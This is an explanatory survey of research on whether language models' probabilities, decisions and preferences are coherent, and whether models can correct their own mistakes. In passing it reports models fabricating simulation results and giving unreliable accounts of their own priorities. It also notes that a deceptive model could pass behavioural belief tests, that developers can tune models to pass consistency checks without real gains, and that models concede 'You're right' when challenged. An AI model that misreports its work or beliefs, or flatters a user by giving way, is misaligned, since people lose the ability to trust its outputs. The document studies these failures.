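Probabilities can contradict each other slightly or badly. Testers usually measure the size of the contradiction with a method from the Dutch book argument, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s. The argument treats a stated probability as the fair price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, as in the earlier example of someone who spent $1.30 on bets that return $1.

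If a system gives A a probability of 0.6 and "not A" a probability of 0.5, a bettor can sell it a ticket that pays $1 if A is true for 60 cents, and one that pays $1 if A is false for 50 cents. The bettor collects $1.10, pays out $1 and keeps 10 cents whether or not A is true. If the two probabilities added up to less than 1, the bettor would profit by buying both tickets instead. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book. De Finetti proved that one exists exactly when no probability distribution fits all the stated numbers.

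The bets are hypothetical, and the profit only measures how incoherent the stated probabilities are. A model's actual choices may not follow those probabilities. Selling twice as many tickets would double the profit, so the measure has to adjust for the stakes. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) divides the guaranteed profit by the total face value of the tickets, which here gives 0.10 / 2 = 0.05. The paper shows that this is also the smallest correction that would make the numbers coherent. Here, lowering each by 0.05 gives 0.55 and 0.45.

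The correction also makes the forecasts more accurate. A common measure of forecast error is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If A happens, the squared errors of the original forecasts, 0.6 and 0.5, add up to 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41, while those of the corrected forecasts, 0.55 and 0.45, add up to 0.405. If A doesn't happen, the totals are 0.61 and 0.605. The correction reduces the total squared error by only 0.005 in either case.

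*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses a different kind of bet. The bettor changes the price of an event from its old value to a new one, and earns log(new/old) if the event happens and log((1 − new)/(1 − old)) if it doesn't. In the example, a bettor who moves the price of A to p and the price of "not A" to 1 − p earns log(p²/0.30) if A happens and log((1 − p)²/0.20) if it doesn't. These amounts are equal when p is about 0.55. The guaranteed profit is then about 0.01, the level at which Paleka and colleagues start counting a check as failed.

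This measure gives more weight to contradictions near 0 and 1. The probabilities 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to 0.9, but the profit is larger, about 0.057. That seems reasonable, because saying 1% instead of 11% is a much bigger mistake than saying 50% instead of 60%.

### Do inconsistent forecasters make worse forecasts?

To find out, Paleka and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on questions whose answers became known only after the models' training data ended. Some questions came from forecasting websites and others from news articles. The researchers turned them into groups of related questions, measured how badly each forecaster violated ten relations, and compared this with its Brier score. A correlation of 1 would mean that accuracy falls exactly in step with consistency:

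| Check | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check predicted accuracy well on both question sets, but on the news questions, forecasters who did better on the negation check tended to be less accurate. This is possibly because the conditional check is harder to pass by accident. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks but fails the conditional check, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

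Better models may simply be better at both consistency and forecasting. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge this and, for comparison, correlated the Brier scores with error rates on MMLU, a general exam for language models. The correlations were 0.55 and 0.38, so the ten checks together tracked the Brier scores only slightly better than an exam that does not test forecasting.

Andrews and Sarkar found a closer link in 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked 14 questions about the next day, each in a separate session. A program then searched for the most profitable combination of bets on all 14 answers, which tests every relation among them at once. In one case, a model gave two neighbouring ranges of returns probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, which add up to 0.7833, but gave the combined range a probability of 0.8167.

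The average guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores, which measure accuracy, varied only from 0.197 to 0.216, but ranking the models by either measure gave nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed reliably in coherence and only 32 in accuracy. Some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training, which makes their accuracy scores less trustworthy.

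These results make consistency useful for comparing forecasters before anyone knows the outcomes. They don't show that making a particular model more consistent would make it much more accurate. Logic guarantees only a tiny improvement, as the Brier scores for A and "not A" showed, so most of the correlation must come from something else the better models share.

### Separate conversations and shared ones

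How often a model contradicts itself depends heavily on whether it can see its earlier answers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested three models on 30 groups of related questions about future events. When each question was asked in a separate chat, more than half of the groups contained a contradiction for almost every combination of model and rule. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an 80% chance that Russia would control at least 75% of the Donbas on a certain date, but only a 60% chance that it would control at least 70%. When the same questions were asked in one chat, contradictions fell to 10% of the groups for Gemini and to a single group for Gemma 4 31B.

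The rates for separate chats are probably somewhat too high, because Filbry and colleagues counted any difference, however small, and ran the models with a setting that makes answers vary at random. But Andrews and Sarkar found the same pattern of incoherent answers in GPT-OSS-120B, where randomness can't be the main cause, because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions. Asking all 14 questions at once removed nearly all the incoherence, while irrelevant remarks often increased it, even a mention of a phone battery at 70%.

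Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no common representation that persists from one chat to the next. The results fit this conclusion, but a good score within one chat is weak evidence of a single underlying estimate, because a model that has just written 0.6 for an event can subtract from 1 to get the probability of its negation. A program with a memory passed the linearity test through the same loophole. Agreement between separate sessions is therefore better evidence of such an estimate.

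Asking a model related questions together doesn't always make its answers more consistent. When Li and colleagues sent the commercial model Jev ten related questions about an item in a single request, the sum of its probabilities for a statement and its negation was as far from 1 as when they sent the questions separately.

### A contradiction may come from the way of asking

Even a clear contradiction between separate sessions doesn't prove that the model's internal estimates conflict. Li and colleagues got probabilities from Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, both by reading the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token of its answer and by asking it to write a probability. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should sum to 1, but the sums were off by an average of 0.293 with the first method and 0.122 with the second.

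The errors also went in opposite directions. With token probabilities, the model leaned towards "no" for both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. With written probabilities, it did so in only 10 pairs and leaned towards "yes" for both in 47. Both methods tested the same weights, so a tester who had used only one could easily have mistaken a fault in the method for a fault in the model's beliefs.

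Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) argue in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that a violation shows either that the model's beliefs are incoherent or that the method doesn't report them faithfully, but not which. They tested a Qwen reasoning model on questions that take two steps, such as finding out who directed a film and then where that person was born. Once the model has the director's name, the remaining step can't be harder than the whole question, so the model should be at least as confident about that step as about the whole.

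When the researchers measured confidence as the share of 16 answers that agreed, it was lower on the easier question in 31% of cases. Some of these must be due to chance, since 16 answers give only a rough estimate. When they instead asked the model to state its confidence, they found violations in only 4.9% of cases. But its stated confidence was close to 1 for nearly everything, and probabilities of 1 always multiply correctly, so the lower rate wasn't a sign of better judgement.

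A tester can estimate how much of a violation is noise by asking the same questions twice. Li and colleagues did this with Jev and estimated that random variation alone would produce an average violation of 0.013, far below the 0.064 they measured. Jev also had a systematic bias. When they asked separately about three labels of which exactly one applied, its probabilities added up to 1.14 on average instead of 1.

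### Updating on evidence

Coherence also restricts how probabilities may change. To apply Bayes' rule to several hypotheses, an agent multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the new evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Filbry and colleagues tested this with invented proteins whose properties follow known distributions. In one example, a model had to decide which of four equally likely proteins had produced a measurement. The measurement was about 29 times as probable for one protein as for a second, and practically impossible for the other two, so the right probabilities were 0.967 and 0.033. Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643 and 0.357 when it had to answer immediately, but got both numbers right when it could write out its reasoning first.

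The distributions determine the correct result in this task, but Twenty Questions has no answer key, so the researchers checked each model against itself. They asked the model how likely each animal would be to get a "yes" to each question, used those probabilities to calculate which animal was likely to be the hidden one, and compared the result with the model's own overall judgement. The two diverged after a few questions when the models did not write out their reasoning, but Gemma stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions when it did.

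A harder version of the protein task has no exact formula and requires a simulation, so reasoning alone wasn't enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out that it needed a simulation, but it couldn't run code and made up the results. It gave a probability of 0.847 for a protein whose correct probability was about 0.261. With access to Python, it wrote a correct simulation and got 0.266. Written reasoning and code evidently let a model calculate an update that it can't produce in one step. A correct result therefore shows that the whole system can do the calculation, but not that the network keeps a running set of coherent probabilities.

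Another check is whether a model's probabilities drift in a predictable direction. Someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow has a reason to be more confident today. Mathematicians call a sequence a martingale if the expected next value, given everything so far, always equals the current value. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested for this property by having a model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view.

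Suppose the model gives option C a probability of 0.6. If that probability rises to 0.7 after the model answers C and falls to 0.45 after any other answer, the average is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.6, so there is no drift. If the two values were 0.8 and 0.6, the average would be 0.72, an upward drift. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues read these probabilities from the model's token probabilities. A tester without access to token probabilities would have to estimate the answer probabilities from many repeated runs.

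Llama often settled on wrong answers. On a set of common-sense questions, it was right 78% of the time when asked once, but the answers it settled on over long runs were right only 50% of the time. Putting five answers from independent runs into the prompt at the start reduced the drift and brought accuracy back to 78%.

### Consistent and wrong

Many bad forecasters pass consistency checks. One who answers 50% to everything fails the conditional check, but a system that gives each individual label in the three-label test a probability of 1/3, and each negation 2/3, satisfies all the relations that Li and colleagues tested without reading the question. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is also perfectly coherent.

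A more realistic problem is a false belief that the model holds consistently, like the earlier one about Sydney. Questions about neighbouring facts may expose such an error, but only if the model answers them correctly.

The relations themselves can also be faulty. Filbry and colleagues treated asking whether courts would "block" certain restrictions on postal ballots as equivalent to asking whether courts would "strike down" the restrictions. But a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. One model gave 70% to the first question and 60% to the second. The researchers counted this as a contradiction, though both numbers could be right.

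Developers can also improve the score without improving much else. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o mini related questions and replaces its answers with the bettor's corrected prices, such as 0.55 in the example above. The forecaster became more consistent on the relations used for the corrections, but neither its consistency on other relations nor its accuracy reliably improved.

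Kim and colleagues also trained Llama to give early answers that matched its later ones. The drift shrank considerably, while accuracy on the common-sense questions stayed at 77–78%. They note that this training stabilises a model's beliefs whether or not they are true.

The correlations between consistency and accuracy come from models that nobody had tuned to pass these checks, so the correlations may not hold once developers start tuning for the checks. Paleka and colleagues suggest guarding against this by drawing the checks at random from a large set and having a second model look for those the first is likely to fail.

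## Do a model's beliefs, choices and preferences fit together?

Consistency checks compare a system's answers with one another. With an agent, it matters just as much whether its answers agree with its actions. For example, a model may put a patient's risk of kidney disease at 30% and then advise against screening, although its instructions are to recommend screening at 20% or above. Comparing the estimate with the advice is easy, but it is harder to say what a match would show, because people usually think of beliefs and preferences as internal to the system.

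### Belief as whatever predicts behaviour

According to interpretationism, which Daniel Dennett popularised, a system has a belief if treating it as a rational agent with that belief predicts its behaviour well enough, whatever its internal workings. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, quote a version by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman that applies to beliefs and desires together. If this view is right, behavioural tests could in principle show whether a model has beliefs.

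An obvious objection to interpretationism is that attributing a belief to a system may predict its behaviour even if the system doesn't have that belief. Block's machine only looks up its replies in a table of conversations, but someone who treated it as an intelligent person would predict them well. An interpretationist can either accept that the machine has beliefs or add a requirement about how the system works inside, which a behavioural test can't check. Interpretationism also doesn't specify how accurate the predictions must be for a system to count as having beliefs.

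Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether models have beliefs, and note that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that they do. Their experiment is useful either way, because it measures how much of a model's behaviour a single belief would predict.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder collected 500 cases in each of three domains, and each case had an unknown yes-or-no fact:

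- whether a patient in a US health survey has chronic kidney disease
- whether a certain player in the game Werewolf, in which players try to work out each other's secret roles, is a werewolf
- whether the first of two groups in a social science experiment had the higher average result.

Each of nine models received sixteen separate questions about every case. Three were about how likely the fact was, and thirteen called for a decision. Twelve of the decisions covered four thresholds, each presented in three ways. For a threshold of 20%, the first version was an instruction to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. In the second, missing a sick patient was four times as bad as screening a healthy one. The third was a bet that gained 4 points if the patient was sick and lost 1 point otherwise. Someone who maximises the expected result should say yes to all three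 or to none.

The researchers then supposed that each case has one latent variable z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, where a = 1 means yes, the formula is

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · logit(z)

The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, p / (1 − p). Each question has its own α and β, and β must be positive. The threshold, where the model answers yes half the time, is at logit(z) = −α/β, and a larger β makes the switch from no to yes sharper. For example, with a threshold of 20% and β = 4, the model answers yes 4% of the time at z = 0.1 and 90% of the time at z = 0.3. The model's numerical probability estimates vary around z, which ties z to the probability scale.

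After fitting the formulas on some cases, Smolin and Wilder tested them on new ones. They estimated z from the three likelihood answers to predict the thirteen decisions, then estimated it from the decisions to predict the likelihood answers. For highly capable models, the predictions put about 80 to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order (a measure called concordance), compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions for weaker models were much worse. For the best models, the predictions stayed accurate even with formulas fitted on other domains and other ways of presenting the decision.

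A tester may not need all sixteen answers. In the best models, one stated probability achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of the other answers combined. Weaker models also showed framing effects. They often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision worded differently. These effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds the researchers plotted.

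### Why the formula has to be restrictive

Without limits on the formulas, a single number z could encode any behaviour. Its digits could list the model's decisions, with 0.1011… standing for yes, no, yes, yes. Predicting withheld answers guards against copying, but without limits on the formulas, z could still encode any pattern that links the answers, whether or not the pattern resembles a belief.

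Requiring β to be positive means a higher z can only make a yes more likely. Thirteen decisions have 2^13 = 8,192 possible combinations. If every decision had a sharp threshold, a single variable z could produce at most 14 of them, because the decisions would switch from no to yes one after another as z rose. Real answers are noisier, so other combinations can occur. A good fit is still informative, because the formula makes most of those combinations improbable. Smolin and Wilder also tried a second latent variable and more flexible rising curves, but neither detectably improved the predictions.

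The restriction doesn't make z a belief in the everyday sense. A medical risk calculator with an adjustable threshold would fit the formula perfectly. Sixteen questions about one fact seem too narrow a test of belief, since a person's beliefs affect what they do in far more varied situations. An interpretationist could say that the calculator does have a belief about the patient, but that seems less plausible.

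A further experiment suggests that z isn't simply stored in the weights. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half the variance in the answers to a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. So the same weights and evidence led to different estimates, depending on the reasoning the model happened to write. Answers that followed the same reasoning also generally predicted each other better than answers that followed different reasoning. If these models have beliefs, at least part of each belief forms during the conversation.

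### When the stated number leaves something out

Suppose a model estimates that each of 100 patients has a 30% risk of a disease, then diagnoses half of them with it. If its diagnoses reflect no information about the patients' risk beyond that estimate, the disease should be equally common in both halves. If 45% of the diagnosed patients have the disease but only 15% of the others do, the diagnoses reflected information that the stated probability left out.

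In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on four models and four medical tasks. In all sixteen combinations, the model's decisions contained information about the disease that its stated probabilities lacked. Recalibrating the probabilities didn't remove this difference, but it was often small. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the disease by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, but by only 5–6% for DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of GPT-5.

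A model can fail this test without having a second, hidden belief. If its stated number is a noisy reading of the same estimate that drives its decision, the decision adds information because it is another reading of that estimate. Inferring z from all sixteen answers averages out much of this noise. Smolin and Wilder ran a similar check using z and found that little information was missing for highly capable models.

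Yamin and colleagues also tested whether a higher stated probability moves a model's choices towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill. The data clearly supported this in nine of the sixteen combinations and clearly contradicted it in one, Llama's decisions about children with fever. The researchers proved that these two requirements are all that a tester can check in this setting without assuming what the model values. If a model meets both, some roughly rational agent that really held the stated beliefs would have behaved the same way, but a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass. The researchers describe passing as closer to failing to disprove the reported belief than to proving it.

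### Betting against one's own forecast

Larger gaps appeared in seven older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked these models how likely various future events were. Separately, they gave each model $100 to bet at the odds on a forecasting website. A model that gives an event a 70% chance when the market gives it 40% should bet that it will happen. No model bet on the side its own forecast favoured more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time.

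Poor arithmetic can't explain this for GPT-4o or the Gemini models, which bet perfectly on a fair coin at similar odds. The market's odds are also evidence, so seeing them could be a good reason to bet less, but it gives no obvious reason to bet on the other side.

Pal and colleagues ran two more tests. In one, models could use a search tool that reliably gave correct answers, but were told to use it only if unsure. In the other, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. Models that act on their confidence should search less and defend their answers more when confidence is high. Most models showed this pattern only moderately, and some models' searches had almost no relation to their confidence.

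Good calibration didn't ensure that a model's actions followed its confidence. Across the three tests, the average correlation between calibration and acting on stated confidence was only 0.17. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026), a study of chess with hidden information, explains that a model can act exactly as its stated probabilities require even when they are badly calibrated, and can also ignore probabilities that are well calibrated. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models with useful confidence estimates ignored them and kept answering questions when heavy penalties for wrong answers made it better to abstain.

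### Models, tasks or measures?

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built a task to find out where such decisions go wrong. The correct probability follows from a table of data in the prompt. They asked the model for the probability and the decision separately, and told it the penalty for each kind of mistake.

Suppose the correct probability of an event is 0.3, and the loss is 2 for a false alarm and 8 for a miss. Raising the alarm has an expected loss of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, and staying silent has an expected loss of 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. If the model states a probability of 0.1, silence appears to have the lower expected loss, at 0.8 against 1.8. A model that follows this number and stays silent has an expected loss 1.0 higher than necessary, entirely because its belief is inaccurate. If it raises the alarm anyway, it avoids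 this extra loss, and it may have based the decision on a different estimate from the one it stated.

Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 with a medium amount of reasoning made no mistakes that hurt its results on the easiest tables. Without reasoning, it often failed to act on its own probability estimates. Even when the prompt supplied the probability, it chose the matching action only 87–90% of the time. On the hardest tables, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly mainly because their probability estimates were inaccurate.

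These studies suggest that models, tasks and measures all contribute to the differences in results. Smolin and Wilder used the same questions and scoring for nine models and got much better predictions for the stronger ones. Sun and colleagues found that the task also made a difference for one small model, Qwen3-8B. Its losses came mainly from inaccurate beliefs when it forecast hail, but relatively more from the step from belief to action when it read clinical notes.

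The results depend heavily on how confidence is measured. Pal and colleagues found that probabilities calculated from tokens were much worse calibrated than probabilities the models stated in words, yet agreed better with what the models did. Studies also score decisions differently. Smolin and Wilder fitted a separate threshold to each question, so a model that is told to act at 20% but always waits for 40% still counts as predictable. Pal and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues, instead compared each action with what the stated number required.

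The optimistic and pessimistic results are therefore partly compatible. In capable models, stated probabilities and decisions contain mostly the same information, but whether a model applies its stated probability correctly varies more with the task and with whether the model can reason first. It is unclear how far Pal and colleagues' results apply to current models, because the later studies used different tests.

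When Sun and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on its decisions alone, the decisions improved considerably but the stated probabilities hardly did. Training on the probabilities alone improved the probabilities more than the decisions. If one internal estimate determined both, improving it should have helped both. The decisions and stated probabilities therefore seem to depend at least partly on different processes in this small model.

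### Choices that some preference could explain

Economists have long tested whether a person's choices fit together without asking what the person wants. Suppose a shopper has $12 to spend on apples and bread:

| | Apples | Loaves | Basket bought | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 each | $2 each | 2 apples, 5 loaves | $9 |
| Tuesday | $2 each | $1 each | 5 apples, 2 loaves | $9 |

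Each day the shopper could have bought the other basket and had $3 left for more food. If the shopper always prefers more food, Monday's choice implies a preference for the first basket and Tuesday's implies a preference for the second, so no fixed preference can explain both choices.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such conflicts. Basket A is revealed preferred to basket B if the shopper bought A when B cost no more, or if a chain of such choices leads from A to B. GARP requires that the shopper then never buys B when A costs less.

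In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function explains them. A utility function gives every basket a number, and here it has to increase with the amount of food and make each purchase at least as good as anything else the shopper could afford. The proof constructs such a function by assigning each purchase i a value Uᵢ and each dollar spent on it a positive value λᵢ. These satisfy

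Uⱼ ≤ Uᵢ + λᵢ × (cost of basket j − cost of basket i)

for every pair of purchases, with both costs at the prices of purchase i. Many different functions usually explain the same purchases, so passing GARP shows only that at least one exists.

A GARP test may also be too easy to pass. Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987 that researchers measure the test's power by how often random choices would fail it. Suppose a shopper spends all the money on each day but divides it at random, and can buy fractions of apples and loaves. The two choices conflict only if each basket would also have been affordable on the other day. This is true of one third of the possible baskets on each day, so a random shopper fails with a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, or about 11%. By the earlier formula, a pass raises the odds that the shopper is following a fixed preference rather than choosing at random by a factor of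 at most 1 / (1 − 1/9) = 1.125. If only the budget changes between days, a shopper who spends all the money cannot fail.

More budgets with varied prices make the test harder. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Chen, Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo divide budgets between options involving risk, delay, other people's payoffs and food. Its choices came closer to satisfying GARP than human participants' choices did, but they became less consistent when the researchers presented the task differently. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show a limit of Bronars's measure. A program that always spends half its money on each good also satisfies GARP, so a test that detects random choices may still not distinguish a preference from a simple rule.

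### From one ranking to a system of values

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, extended the approach from budgets to 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They gave 23 models pairs of these outcomes and asked which outcome in each pair the model preferred. A utility function can't explain a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Comparing three outcomes in pairs has 8 possible results, and 2 of them are cycles, so a model that chose at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time. The largest models produced cycles less than 1% of the time.

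Mazeika and colleagues also represented each outcome's utility as a bell curve with a fitted mean and variance. The chance that a model prefers x to y then depends on x's mean minus y's mean, divided by the square root of the summed variances. If this ratio is 1, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. Larger models' preferences fitted this pattern better, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models develop value systems in a meaningful sense.

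The low rate of cycles is strong evidence against random choice, but any fixed scoring rule also avoids cycles, even one that ranks outcomes by how pleasant the words sound. The test also relied mainly on stated preferences, and models could not answer "neither". Because the researchers pooled results from both orders of the options, a model that always picked the first option would look indifferent rather than incoherent.

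In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) questioned whether surveys reveal stable properties of language models. They tested three assumptions behind surveys of whether models share the values of particular cultures: that the result comes from the model rather than the survey's design, that agreement with a culture on some issues predicts agreement on others, and that prompts can reliably make a model represent a culture. They concluded that these surveys have significant limitations. This doesn't refute the low rate of cycles, but a model can rank outcomes without cycles in one format and rank them differently in another.

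### Stated interests and chosen rooms

One way to go beyond surveys is to test whether a model acts on its stated preferences. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) first asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about. They then let each model move through four virtual rooms, each containing 20 letters. One room had letters about the model's favourite topics, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks or criticism of the model.

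In one condition the model could explore freely. In another it received 200 coins, but entering the favourite room cost 20 and entering the criticism room only 2. In the third, entering the criticism room earned 20 coins and the favourite room only 2. Each model had ten sessions per condition. The table shows the average number of letters it read in the favourite room, followed by the number in the criticism room:

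| Model | Free exploration | Favourite room costs more | Criticism room pays more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.6 / 2.0 | 6.0 / 4.0 | 3.6 / 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.8 / 2.3 | 3.8 / 3.6 | 2.5 / 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 2.6 / 2.4 | 3.3 / 2.8 | 2.3 / 5.8 |

Opus 4 followed its stated interests most closely, while Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no preference when it could explore freely. The prices are hard to interpret because nobody told the models what the coins were for. The models also got their balances and the entry fee wrong, and Sonnet 4 sometimes got stuck in loops. Switching to the criticism room could mean that a model valued coins more than its favourite topics, or only that it treated a rising score as the goal.

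Tagliabue and Dung reasonably argue that agreement between independent measures is better evidence of a preference than any single measure, but their measures may not be fully independent. A model that tends to continue text about consciousness might name that topic when asked what it prefers and also pick the letters about it, without weighing one option against another.

### The same behaviour, different goals

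To infer an agent's preferences from its choices, we need to know what it believes. Suppose a model decides not to diagnose a patient as ill. If it puts the probability of illness at 10%, it may consider a false alarm and a missed illness equally bad. If it puts the probability at 60%, the same decision makes sense only if it considers a false alarm more than 1.5 times as bad as a missed illness.

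In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used models' medical decisions and stated probabilities to infer how much weight each model gave to avoiding each mistake. The inferred weights matched 61–82% of the decisions, depending on the model, while the models' self-reported weights matched only 24–58%. Some of this gap is expected because the researchers chose the inferred weights to fit the decisions, but the models' own accounts of their priorities were clearly unreliable. Including a model's own earlier probability in the prompt also changed the inferred weights and made the models less likely to put off a diagnosis.

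Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that the problem remains even if an observer knows everything an agent would ever do. They describe an agent by a reward function, which stands for its goals, and a planner, which turns those goals into behaviour and may do so well or badly. Sonnet 4's visits to the criticism room, for example, fit each of these explanations:

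- It wants coins and pursues them rationally.
- It wants to avoid coins and always does the opposite of what would achieve this.
- It wants nothing and follows a fixed rule that leads to that room.

The first two explanations differ only by a minus sign in the goal and another in the planner, which cancel out, and the third explanation doesn't require a goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any pair of planner and reward must contain enough information to produce the behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But a small, fixed amount of extra code can turn a program for the behaviour into a pair with absurd goals, such as a perfectly rational planner whose only reward is for doing exactly what the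 agent does anyway. The absurd pair is therefore almost as simple as any pair can be, and a realistic explanation, with sensible goals and particular weaknesses, may well be longer.

An observer therefore has to add assumptions that don't come from the behaviour, as all the tests above do. Yamin and colleagues don't let the value of an action depend on the individual patient, because otherwise a model could value whatever it does. Smolin and Wilder's formula has the same ambiguity as the pair of minus signs, because replacing z with 1 − z and reversing the sign of every β leaves all the predicted decisions unchanged. They exclude this version by requiring β to be positive and by tying z to the model's stated probabilities. The second step assumes that a higher stated probability reflects a stronger belief. This is plausible for most models, but a model that systematically misreported its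 beliefs would violate it, and its decisions alone couldn't show whether its beliefs were reversed.

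## Can a model find and fix its own mistakes?

An agent whose beliefs and choices fit together will still make mistakes, so it also matters whether it can repair them. Suppose a shop has 4 boxes of 12 eggs, 5 eggs break, and a model has to work out how many are left. It calculates 4 × 12 = 46 and 46 − 5 = 41. To correct itself, it has to detect that 41 is wrong, locate the error in the multiplication, and repair it by calculating 48 − 5 = 43. A model may manage one of these steps and fail at another. It may also reach 43 by solving the problem again from scratch, without noticing any error.

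### Correcting 40% of errors and losing accuracy

A model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. A tester asks it to recheck every answer, and it fixes 12 of the 30 wrong answers but changes 14 of the 70 right answers to wrong ones. It has corrected 40% of its errors, yet its score has fallen from 70 to 68.

If a is the share of answers that were right at first, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and k the share of right answers that it spoils, then

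change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

This is positive only if a is below c / (c + k). In the example, the break-even point is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or about 67%, and the model started at 70%. At the same rates on harder questions, if the model started with 50 right answers, it would fix 20 wrong ones, spoil 10 right ones and end with 60 right.

A model can have a high correction rate without being able to spot errors. On yes-or-no questions, a program that always switches its answer corrects every error but also makes every right answer wrong. Testers therefore have to challenge right answers too, in the same words. If they challenge only wrong answers, the challenge reveals that the answer is wrong, and the correction is no longer intrinsic.

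Some early studies gave the model the same information by using the true answers to decide when it should stop revising. In the example, this would protect all 70 right answers and raise accuracy to 82 instead of lowering it to 68. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) removed this help in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, and found that the models of the time struggled to correct their reasoning and sometimes did worse after revising.

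Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the literature in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found no study in which models corrected their own mistakes on general tasks when the only feedback came from prompting a language model. Self-correction worked with reliable outside feedback or after large-scale fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples).

### Giving way under challenge

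Users often question an answer without giving a reason. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured how small open models react to this on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. After every answer, right or wrong, the models received the message "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" They could write a reply of limited length before giving their final answer:

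| Model and questions | Reply limit (tokens) | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC | 1,024 | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

The short limit cut the Qwen models off before they had finished reasoning, which mostly hid their ability to correct themselves. OLMo-2 7B had room to finish and still seemed to lose accuracy, though the loss was small enough to be due to chance. Its starting accuracy was 76.6%, above its break-even point of 74.2%.

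An apology was a poor sign that a model had changed its answer. On MMLU, OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its full-length replies with a concession such as "You're right", but it abandoned only 19.7% of its correct answers.

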